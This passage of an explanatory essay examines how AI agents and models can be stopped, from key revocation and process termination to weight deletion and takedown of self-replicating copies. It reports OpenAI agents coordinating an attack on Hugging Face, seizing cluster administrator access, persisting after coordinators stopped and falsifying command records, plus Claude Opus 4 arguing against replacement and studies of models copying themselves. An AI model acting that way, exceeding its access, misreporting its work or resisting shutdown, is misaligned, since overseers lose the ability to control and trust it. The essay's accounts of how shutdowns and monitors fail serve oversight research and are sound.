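Most such programs, however, send a request to a hosted model for each new step. The ten thousand agents may therefore depend on three or four gateways, which makes hosted models a choke point. If the companies that run the gateways refuse the requests, the agents run out of instructions within minutes. The companies can do this without knowing where the computers are.

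The companies can only block requests they recognise. They can block particular accounts, or look for the program's name or its standard opening instructions. An owner can disguise the name and the instructions, so the block works best against people who are not trying to evade it. Blocking also does not stop anything that runs without calling the model. For example, the two scripts that the agent Ash set looping in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues would have kept running.

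An agent that has lost access to its only model cannot work out a way around the block, because it needs the model to do so, and somebody else has to arrange an alternative. The owner may have given the program a list of substitute models to try in turn whenever a request fails. Without such a list, the owner can switch models by hand. TecAdmin advises programmers to keep the model's name in a single setting, so that switching takes a one-line change. This is sensible advice for a business that depends on its agent, but following it makes revoking access to a model less effective. To stop the agent this way, all the other providers would have to refuse access as well, including those in countries where the government seeking the stop has no authority.

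If the owner downloads an open-weight model and runs it on the same computer as the agent, there is no key for anyone to revoke. TecAdmin recommends this to readers who want to avoid forced changes, since a provider can't retire a model that runs on the reader's own server. Ansari treats local models as a limit on how far his ratings apply, and cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. The largest models need far more memory than a home computer has, so an agent that switches to a local model usually gets a weaker one. However, Ansari observes that models small enough for consumer machines are becoming more capable.

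### What revocation stops

The four questions about output, actions, restarting and surviving copies have different answers for each kind of revocation.

| Act | Output | Actions | Restart without a new decision | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the agent's model key | Stops for that key | Stop once queued steps finish, unless scripts run without the model | Only with a spare key or substitute model | The program, its tools and the weights |
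| Withdrawing a model version | Stops for all customers of that service | Stop in the same way | Yes, if the provider reroutes requests or the program has a substitute | Every customer's program and the weights |
| Suspending the owner's cloud account | Stops for that agent | Stop, apart from those already sent | Only if a copy of the program runs elsewhere | Stored files and the weights |
| Withdrawing tool credentials | Continues | Stop only through those tools | The program never stopped | The program and the weights |
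| Refusing scattered agents | Stops for agents the providers recognise | Stop, apart from background scripts | Yes, with a substitute or local model | A program on every machine |

Revoking access is one step towards removing the furniture maker's agent, but it does not normally remove the model. The suspension of Fable 5 came closest, because customers everywhere lost the model and nothing restored it automatically. But the government had ordered the suspension while Anthropic held the weights, so for 19 days the suspension depended on Anthropic continuing to comply. If Anthropic had made the decision itself, the suspension would have counted as a removal, provided that no instance was still running inside the company and that Anthropic controlled every copy, including any on its cloud partners' servers.

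## Terminating the processes that run the model and the agent

A developer that revokes the furniture maker's key still runs the model for everyone else. To stop the model, engineers have to shut down the software that runs it. A process is a running program, and each server's operating system can end any process on that server. The furniture maker's agent program is one process on a rented server. The model runs as at least one process on every inference server.

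### Requesting an exit and forcing one

Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers, has two main signals for ending a process. SIGTERM requests an exit, and programmers can write a program to finish its current work first or to ignore the signal. SIGKILL makes the operating system stop the process and reclaim its memory, and nothing in the program's code can block this.

An inference server that receives SIGTERM usually stops accepting new requests, finishes the answers in progress and exits. SIGKILL cuts those answers off. Either way, the weights disappear from the server's memory but stay in the file on disk. The choice of signal matters more for the agent program, because SIGKILL can end it between making a payment and recording it.

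Engineers often combine SIGTERM and SIGKILL. Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, sends SIGTERM, waits 30 seconds by default, and then sends SIGKILL to any process still running.

Neither signal passes through the model, so SIGKILL, unlike a typed "stop", works regardless of what the model would have written next. But an agent may have more than one process. The looping scripts that the agent Ash started for a stranger ran separately from the agent program, so ending the program would not necessarily have ended them. An agent with enough permissions could also start a second copy of its own program, or a small program that restarts the first. Ending every process in the agent's container, or wiping the machine, is therefore safer than killing the one process that staff know about.

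### Why killed servers come back

An orchestrator repeatedly counts the running copies of a server process and starts more whenever there are fewer than engineers have specified, whether a process crashed or somebody killed it on purpose.

Suppose the model's developer runs 1,000 inference servers, 200 in each of five regions, and its routing software spreads requests evenly among them. An engineer kills all 200 server processes in one region. The orchestrator's target for that region is still 200, so it starts 200 new processes. While these take a few minutes to load the weights, the other four regions handle the requests. The region then returns to service without any human decision.

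If the engineer sets the region's target to zero instead, the orchestrator itself ends the 200 processes and doesn't replace them. The remaining 800 servers now do the work of 1,000, so each carries 1,000 ÷ 800 = 1.25 times its normal load. The load grows faster with each further region:

| Regions with a target of zero | Servers left | Extra load on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 25% |
| 2 | 600 | 67% |
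| 3 | 400 | 150% |
| 4 | 200 | 400% |
| 5 | 0 | Service ends |

Whether customers notice depends on spare capacity. If the servers normally run at 70 per cent of capacity, closing one region raises that to about 88 per cent, and customers may see nothing. Closing another would push demand to about 117 per cent of capacity, so some requests would wait or fail. Many services also use an autoscaler, software that raises the target when the load grows. After one region closed, an autoscaler with enough spare machines could raise the other four from 200 servers each to 250, returning the model to 1,000 servers.

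The service ends only when all five targets are zero and nothing raises them again. That requires switching off the autoscaler and changing the stored configuration. Many companies use deployment software that compares the live settings with a file and corrects any difference, so if the file still specifies 200 servers, the software will undo the shutdown. An on-call engineer who gets an outage alarm and has not heard about the decision may do the same by hand.

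A developer could prepare one command that does all of this at once, but companies keep regions separate partly so that one mistaken command can't take down the whole service. A global stop needs strict limits on who can use it, and it needs testing, which is awkward on a service that customers depend on. Without a global stop, engineers would have to work through the five regions during an emergency while the model kept answering from the regions they hadn't reached.

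### The agent program and the model run at different firms

If the developer closes all five regions on a Friday, the furniture maker's agent program keeps running on the company's own rented server. Its requests to the model fail, so it waits and tries again, as most such programs do. It still carries out any remaining steps from the model's last answer. When the developer restores the service on Tuesday, the next request succeeds and the buying resumes, though nobody at the furniture maker has decided that it should. If the program had a substitute model on its list, it would have switched to that model and continued without pausing.

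If the furniture maker kills its agent program, the model's servers keep running and may finish an answer that no program is waiting for. If the company has its own orchestrator with a target of one running copy, the orchestrator will restart the agent program within seconds. To keep the program stopped, the company has to set that target to zero and cancel the Monday timer.

Neither firm can send a signal to a process on the other's servers. Either can stop this particular agent, but both firms must act to stop both pieces of software. The exception is a service like Anthropic's hosted agents, where one firm runs both.

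Some products combine termination with revocation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or an entire company account. It then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. This combination is sensible because a program that restarts would still be unable to use its tools. The vendor claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of credentials the product has on record.

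### What a killed agent leaves half done

Suppose staff kill the agent program just after it has ordered pine and paid the deposit, but before it updates the ledger. If a timer restarts the program on Monday, it will find no pine order in the ledger and probably buy the same pine again. Killing the program and letting it restart automatically can therefore do more damage than letting it run for another minute.

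Databases offer partial protection by grouping changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. If the program stops halfway through updating the ledger, the database discards the unfinished group. But a transaction covers only the company's own database and cannot withdraw an order from a sawmill. Programmers can give each order a unique number and reuse that number if the order is sent again. The recipient's system can then ignore the repeat, but only if it checks the numbers.

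The agent program may put tool calls, such as e-mails and payments, in a queue for another process to send one by one. That process keeps running after the agent program is killed, so staff also have to pause it and then decide what to do with each remaining item.

When an agent is faulty but not doing serious harm, the company can stop it in an order that limits the mess:

1. Cancel the timer and set the orchestrator's target to zero, with enough grace time for the program to finish or abandon its current step and write its log.
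2. Pause the queue and withdraw the bank credential, so that nothing further goes out.
3. Send SIGKILL to any process that is still running after the time limit.
4. Go through the log and cancel or correct what the agent left open.

Perez calls this kind of stop "sequenced", in contrast to the simple stop of the escalator. This sequence is wrong for an agent that is emptying a bank account or attacking another company, because the grace period gives it more time to do harm. An agent with a command line could also use that time to start something else. The company should withdraw the credentials and kill the processes immediately, even though the clean-up will take longer.

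### Stop categories for machines and kill functions for trading

Machine builders face a similar choice. IEC 60204-1, the international safety standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for a process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | SIGKILL |
| 1 | The machine comes to rest under control, then the power goes off | SIGTERM, a time limit, then SIGKILL |
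| 2 | The machine comes to rest under control and the power stays on | Pausing the program |

An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the risk. Cutting power immediately isn't always safer. On a panel saw with an electric brake, cutting the power lets the blade coast, while a controlled stop uses the power to halt it sooner.

The comparison with software is loose because the standard concerns power to the actuators, the parts that move. An agent's nearest equivalent to an actuator is a tool, such as its bank login, rather than the processor that runs the model. Killing the model's servers while payments wait in a queue is like switching off the saw's control panel while the blade is still turning. Withdrawing the tool credentials is closer to the standard's category 0 stop.

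European rules for algorithmic trading cover actions that outlast the program. An order to buy shares at a set price waits on the exchange's computers until somebody sells at that price, so it can go through after the algorithm that sent it has stopped. Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 (RTS 6) therefore requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

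Article 12 covers the orders, and Article 15 covers the algorithm by requiring a limit on how many times a strategy may execute automatically. Once the strategy reaches that limit, the trading system must switch off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. An orchestrator that automatically restarted the system would defeat this rule. Neither article reverses trades that have already gone through.

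The furniture maker could not simply copy the kill function, because exchanges process cancellations routinely, while a sawmill may already have cut the timber and can refuse. But the company can copy the record-keeping by listing every open order with the agent that placed it, so that staff could start cancelling at once instead of searching through a log.

### Agents that kept working when others stopped

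The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a rare documented case of different organisations stopping different parts of the same activity. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact the text. The investigators had so much data to review that they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which sometimes made mistakes.

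OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages through the shared repository between 8 and 13 July, of which about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

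The work did not depend on any one agent. An early organiser sent its notes to a newly started agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent went on to coordinate large projects. When an agent that maintained a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, received no objection and uploaded its own copy.

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, since they had not discussed running out of budget, but the investigators did not examine the ends of these runs to confirm it. If a process did kill them, it does not seem to have been a response to the attack, since Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports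 that OpenAI was unaware of the hacking.

Activity fell sharply, but the attack continued. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records that agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the leading coordinators had stopped. Killing the coordinators did not end the attack because several hundred agents were working from shared notes and credentials.

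### The victim's stop

Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the vulnerabilities that had let the attacker in, removed the attacker's footholds, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced credentials. METR reports that Hugging Face also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were using a Modal customer's compromised workspace as a base.

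None of this terminated any agent at OpenAI. Hugging Face could kill the attackers' code on its own machines, but the agents ran on servers that it could not reach and whose owner it did not know. It could see only many thousands of actions from a changing set of short-lived sandboxes. Some agents carried on and found that their credentials had stopped working. One agent reasoned that the failure came from an overloaded service and that it should wait for the service to recover.

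Hugging Face wanted AI models to help it reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July but still did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the lockout. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

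OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents worked their way to administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters in the intervening week, from 13 to 19 July. Hugging Face's stop had protected only Hugging Face, so OpenAI still had to stop the agents at their source.

### What OpenAI shut down

OpenAI stopped the activity in stages. The dates come from its own technical report, since its response was outside METR's scope.

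| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 5 July | The compromised repository, which it took offline, and the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | Active ExploitGym runs, starting at 17:37 UTC |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs; six groups of processes, 311 message repositories and 22 administrator accounts that it traced to the agents |
| 23 July | All reported work involving the research model's family; it also locked down the weights |
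| 25 July | All training and inference for the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | One more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic |

The action on 5 July failed within days. OpenAI rebuilt the repository, which erased the agents' messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had started a new message board. These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board existed, so the training may have taught the model to look for such channels. Killing processes and wiping storage do not undo training, because what the model learned is in its weights.

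An alert about unusual activity arrived at 12:03 on 19 July, but staff didn't begin stopping the runs until more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys, and gained control of the cluster. Someone with administrator control can make an orchestrator start new processes, so stopping the original runs was no longer enough. OpenAI also had to delete the processes and accounts that the agents had created, and it began rebuilding the whole cluster.

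The same day, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to the repository using key material and code that earlier agents had left in its storage. They did not need any earlier process to still be running, so files left by a process that has ended can be as urgent for a defender to deal with as a running process.

In the last entry in the table, staff found another version of the model running six days after they had reported all work on the model family shut down. An organisation can only shut down the processes it knows about, and a research laboratory may have many versions of one model in use at once.

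### OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown

OpenAI could have stopped earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. For example, responders traced a 27 June alert from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

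OpenAI now monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts. This monitoring is mandatory when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests, and whenever a model of the more capable Astra class uses tools. A monitor checks the reasoning and actions for signs of problems such as deception, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

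On 27 June, the staff needed a reason to stop the run, whereas under the new rule they would have to show that the alert was false to keep the run going. The alert was true. If the same 30-minute limit had applied to the alert on 19 July, the pause would have been due at 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

At this stage, people still give the order to stop the processes. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of task, agent or test, and a mechanism that would terminate an evaluation if the staff on call do not answer within a short time. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These plans are for terminating processes in OpenAI's own tests and would not apply to a program such as the furniture maker's purchasing agent.

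The exact triggers are still unsettled. When OpenAI published the report, it was developing a severity scale that it said might cover attempts to cross security boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents and bypassing other companies' security controls. One example it gives of the most severe level is violating a critical security boundary.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a false alarm rate, which matters a great deal for a system that stops runs automatically. Suppose a monitor reads 50,000 agent runs a day and wrongly raises a severe alert on one in a thousand. Staff would get 50 false pages a day, about one every 29 minutes, when they have 30 minutes to check each one. They would soon be pausing harmless runs or dismissing alerts too quickly. Automatic termination would relieve the staff but stop 50 harmless runs a day. That may be tolerable for tests, which researchers can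 usually run again, but much less so for an agent that a customer relies on.

There is more evidence about missed cases, but it is mixed. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour after the breach, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would perform in the next incident. Anthropic has tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, half of them escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time.

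A monitor also depends on an accurate record. METR found that agents in the July incident falsified the record of some of their commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, and the agents were trying to fool the program they believed would score them, not a safety monitor. Still, an automatic shutdown that relies on transcripts needs a second source of evidence, such as network logs that the agents cannot alter.

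### Termination under the four tests

| Act | Output | Actions | Restart without a new decision | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing one region's 200 servers | Continues from the other four | Continue | Yes, within minutes | The weights and every customer's program |
| Setting one region's target to zero | Continues from the other four | Continue | The other regions never stopped | The same |
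| Setting all five targets to zero and disabling automatic restart | Stops for everyone using those servers | Stop once queued steps finish, unless a program has a substitute model | No | The same |
| Killing the agent program | Stops for that agent | Stop, apart from queued and sent ones | Yes, if a timer or orchestrator remains | The program's files, its credentials and the weights |

OpenAI's shutdown of its research model went further than any of these, because the company also dealt with the model's files. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and set case-by-case conditions for any return to use. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a smaller part in the attack, remained in public use. If OpenAI found every copy of the research model, and none had left the company, it removed that model and only OpenAI can decide to bring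 it back. A developer that closes all five regions can claim a removal on the same condition.

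## Copies of the weights: retirement, deletion, open release and replication

After engineers stop every process running a model, its weights remain in a file on disk, and loading that file restores the same model. An agent built on that model can also be restored in full if its owner has kept its program and memory files.

The file is also easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers) takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 54 gigabytes, which many laptops can store.

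### Where the copies are

To destroy the furniture maker's model, its developer would have to delete every copy of the weights. Staff would start with the master copy in central storage and the copies in the five regions. Inference servers often keep another copy on a local disk so that they can restart quickly. Training also leaves checkpoints, which are versions saved along the way, and the last of these may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Engineers also make compressed versions that cost less to run, and fine-tuned versions that are trained further for a particular job. These versions have different file names, and one team may not know about the ones another team has made.

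| Where a copy is | Who can delete it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inference servers and regional storage | The developer's engineers | Deployment software treats the missing file as a fault and fetches it again |
| Master copy, checkpoints and adapted versions | A few of the developer's staff | Staff overlook a version |
| Backups | The developer or its backup supplier | A lock blocks deletion for a fixed period |
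| Cloud companies that sell the model | The cloud company, or the developer if the contract gives it that control | The developer has to trust the cloud company's records |
| A customer's isolated network | The customer and its cloud provider | The developer cannot see or reach the copy |
| Downloaded or stolen copies | Whoever has them | Nobody else may know that they exist |

Companies lock backups against deletion because an intruder who could delete them could hold the company to ransom. But the lock also stops a developer from quickly destroying a dangerous model.

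A developer can encrypt every stored copy of the weights in advance and keep the key in a secure device. Destroying the key then immediately makes all of those copies unusable, including forgotten backups. It does not affect a copy that somebody has already decrypted, and a server must decrypt the weights to run them.

### Retirement, archiving and deletion

When a developer announces a model's retirement, this normally means only that customers will lose routine access. Archiving means keeping the weights in storage without running them. Deletion means destroying the copies, and developers rarely announce it.

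In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company. It still retires models, because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in line with their number. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison and lets the company offer an old model again.

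Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can learn from old ones. Anthropic also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it engaged in harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to resist replacement if replaced models are not destroyed.

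Retiring a model may change little. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, to programmers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company made no such promise for other models.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects to the policy in *On model weight preservation*. He imagines a model that turns out to have dangerous abilities, such as building biological weapons, so that Anthropic has to shut it down at once. He argues that if the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights may be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out.

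The commitment as published makes no exception for such a model. Anthropic could reduce the risk by keeping the only copy encrypted and offline, and investigators might need that copy to find out what went wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would also impose a duty to preserve weights. But the security of an offline archive still depends on the people who hold the keys, for as long as the company lasts. The policy costs little and does little harm when the model is an ordinary old one. Häggström's argument is stronger for the kind of model he describes, and it would be better to decide on an exception in advance than to improvise one in an emergency.

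### Deletion by order, and the problem of proof

Governments can order a company to delete a model. Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A settlement that the FTC finalised in May 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed using its users' pictures.

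The FTC was concerned that Everalbum had obtained the data improperly, not that the models might act dangerously. Deleting only the photos would have left the company with the models it had built from them. The order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and required it to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

A sworn statement gives its signers a strong reason to be truthful, but they can swear only to what they know. An inspector can confirm that a file is no longer on a particular disk, but confirming that no copy exists anywhere would require knowing every place where somebody could have put one. Logs help if they record every copy made since training ended and nobody could have altered them.

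Stray copies are also hard to find. An inspector can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and look for other files with the same hash. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash completely and has almost no effect on the model's behaviour. Compressing or fine-tuning the model also changes the hash, and an encrypted copy looks like random data.

A company has less control over copies it has supplied to others. The FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for shoplifters, required the company to delete images and algorithms and to tell third parties to do the same. Rite Aid could not search those firms' computers to check that they had complied.

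The developer of the furniture maker's model has to prepare to prove deletion before anyone asks for it. It can make a credible case if it has kept few copies, encrypted them and logged every transfer. If it starts counting copies only on the day of the deletion order, it can report how many it found but can't show that it found them all.

### Claude on military networks

In 2026, US courts had to consider whether a developer can switch off a copy of its model on a customer's isolated network. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon rejected those limits, cut ties with the company and designated it a supply chain risk.

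The government defended this decision in a federal court in California in March. It argued that Anthropic's continued access to the military's technical systems would create an unacceptable risk, and that the company could try to disable its technology, according to The News' *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied this in a court declaration. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch,'" he wrote, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). He added that the company's staff could not log into a military system to change or disable a model, and could not see what military users typed. Anthropic could supply an update only if both the government and its cloud provider approved.

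Anthropic repeated the point on 22 April in a 96-page filing to the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's argument that it has no visibility into the models after deployment and no technical ability to shut them down, and that the Pentagon can test them beforehand.

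Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because a server that accepts no connection from the developer cannot receive a command from it. The denial does less to address fears about what a supplier might build into a model before delivery. A developer could in principle train a model to refuse certain work under certain conditions, without any remote switch, and testing might miss a condition that rarely occurs. None of these reports describes evidence that Anthropic did so.

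The independence that a military wants from its supplier also prevents the supplier from recalling a model. If Anthropic found a serious fault in Claude, it could withdraw the model from its own commercial service within minutes, as it did with Fable 5. But the copy on the classified network would keep running until the military or its cloud provider stopped it, and only they could delete the file.

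### Open release has no recall

A developer that publishes its weights gives up control over copies of them. It can take the file down from its own page and ask sites such as Hugging Face to do the same, which prevents new downloads there, but it cannot delete the copies people have already made.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a family of models called WizardLM-2. They withdrew them about a day later, explaining that they had missed a required step, testing the models for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the files, and copies soon reappeared online under other accounts, so people could still run the models after Microsoft stopped distributing them.

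The consequences seem to have been small because the models were not especially dangerous. A developer would face the same difficulty with a model that later proved capable of something much more harmful. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) concludes that it is very hard to prevent the use of powerful weights once malicious actors or the public have them, and therefore concentrates on measures that precede release.

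Two of those measures, offering a model only to selected users and restricting the publication of weights, face no technological obstacle. Protections built into the model itself are much less advanced. Researchers have proposed models that run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked copy is useless elsewhere, and models that resist further training, so that users cannot add dangerous abilities. Barnett and colleagues give both proposals their lowest readiness rating, which means that the technology has no working prototypes or that important parts of it remain undefined.

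Some control remains after release, at least over the largest models. Most people cannot afford the hardware to run these models, so they rent it or use a company that runs the model for them, and either kind of company can refuse to serve them. Such refusals would stop the furniture maker from using a banned model, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group with its own machines.

The permanence of an open release also has benefits. No supplier can cut off a user, and an investigator can run the model on private data, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the July attack. These benefits exist because users hold their own copies, which is also why the developer cannot recall the model. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore has to allow for abilities that people discover only later.

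### Models that copy themselves

In all these cases, a person made the copy. A model that could install itself on new computers would be harder to remove, because the number of copies could grow while people were deleting them.

Much of the current debate goes back to METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, from November 2024. It sketched how copies of a model might earn money, for instance by e-mail fraud, spend it on processors, and run on many hidden groups of machines. METR found no decisive barrier to the copies becoming numerous if models acquired the necessary skills. Its argument was theoretical, but researchers have since measured some of those skills.

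Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* describes an early self-replication study that researchers at Fudan University in China posted in December 2024. They told two open-weight models to copy themselves and gave them tools for working with the operating system. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. The study had not been peer reviewed. It showed that a model could install software it already had access to, which is much easier than breaking into somebody else's computer.

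The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, breaks replication into component skills such as obtaining weights, gaining access to computers and remaining on them. In December 2025 it reported that success on its simplified tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. It judged that models were still unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in sequence undetected. For example, a model with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

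In 2026, Palisade Research, a Berkeley group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence by telling models to break into other computers on a test network and install a working copy there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best models' success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year. In another test, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters, moved from a computer in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India. It left a working copy in each country and took about 50 minutes per successful move.

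Palisade planted the weaknesses in the target computers but did not tell the models what they were. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected worse results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes to each new victim would attract attention. A transfer of that size takes about 13 minutes at one gigabit per second and about 11 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

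When outside researchers test a commercial model through its developer's service, neither they nor the model has a copy of its weights, even if the model runs as an agent on their machines. The model can install another model's file, but to copy itself it would have to steal its own weights from the developer. An open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle, because anyone can download its weights.

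### Replication on cheap devices

The most recent results concern much smaller computers. Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), tested whether models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, and reported the results in the post *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They warn that defenders would struggle to stop a model spread across such devices, because no single switch would turn off every copy. They expect the spread to be slow, with the number of copies doubling over a period of days.

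They tested the parts of this process separately:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A 9-billion-parameter model sets up inference on unfamiliar hardware | Succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types |
| A 26-billion-parameter model runs split across 15 Android TV boxes | Produced 0.39 tokens per second |
| Open-weight models copy themselves across 8 cloud machines imitating Android devices | Only GLM-5.2 completed the full cycle, reaching all 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

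At 0.39 tokens per second, the TV boxes would take about 21 minutes to write a 500-token answer and about 36 hours to finish a task that needed 50,000 tokens of reasoning and commands. That is too slow for most hacking against an alert defender, but perhaps fast enough to hack devices that nobody monitors.

The copying test was also easier than the real task. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), each imitation device had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed.

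Kurtzer is right that nothing in these tests replicated by its own means. The separate server matters particularly for shutdown, because a system that depends on one can be switched off at a central point. Zhou and Freeman disclosed the separate server, however, and their warning is about future models. Their rough estimate is that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one small enough for such devices will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Even then, it would only match GLM-5.2's performance on devices without locks.

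Because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, its developer could not call it back if a later test showed that it could spread under realistic conditions.

### Growth against takedown

Whether defenders could clear a replicating model depends on how fast it spreads and how fast they remove copies. A simple formula, borrowed from the study of populations, shows how the two rates interact:

n(t) = n₀ · e^((r − k)t)

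Here n₀ is the number of copies at the start, n(t) the number after t days, r the daily growth rate and k the daily takedown rate. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for an AI model outside a test. A growth rate of r = 0.10 means that copies double about every seven days, which fits the "days" that Zhou and Freeman expect. Starting from 1,000 copies:

| Takedown rate k | Copies after 30 days |
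|---|---|
| 0 | about 20,100 |
| 0.01 | about 14,900 |
| 0.08 | about 1,820 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 0.20 | about 50 |

At a daily removal rate of k = 0.08, the defenders remove copies every day, but the total still grows. At k = 0.20, the total shrinks at a net rate of 0.10 per day and falls from 1,000 copies to one in about 69 days, because ln(1,000) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 69. If the defenders stop then, the last copy can multiply back to 1,000 in another 69 days.

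Hidden copies make the problem worse. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 copies are on machines that the defenders cannot find or have no authority to touch. At k = 0.20, the other 950 fall to about 47 in 30 days, while the hidden 50 grow to about 1,000. The defenders' list of infected machines would become much shorter, but the total number of copies would rise slightly.

Early action helps more than these averages suggest. If each copy spreads at random at rate r = 0.10 and disappears at random at rate k = 0.08, a single copy and all its descendants have an 80 per cent chance of eventually dying out (k ÷ r = 0.8). For ten copies the chance is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰), and for 1,000 it is practically zero.

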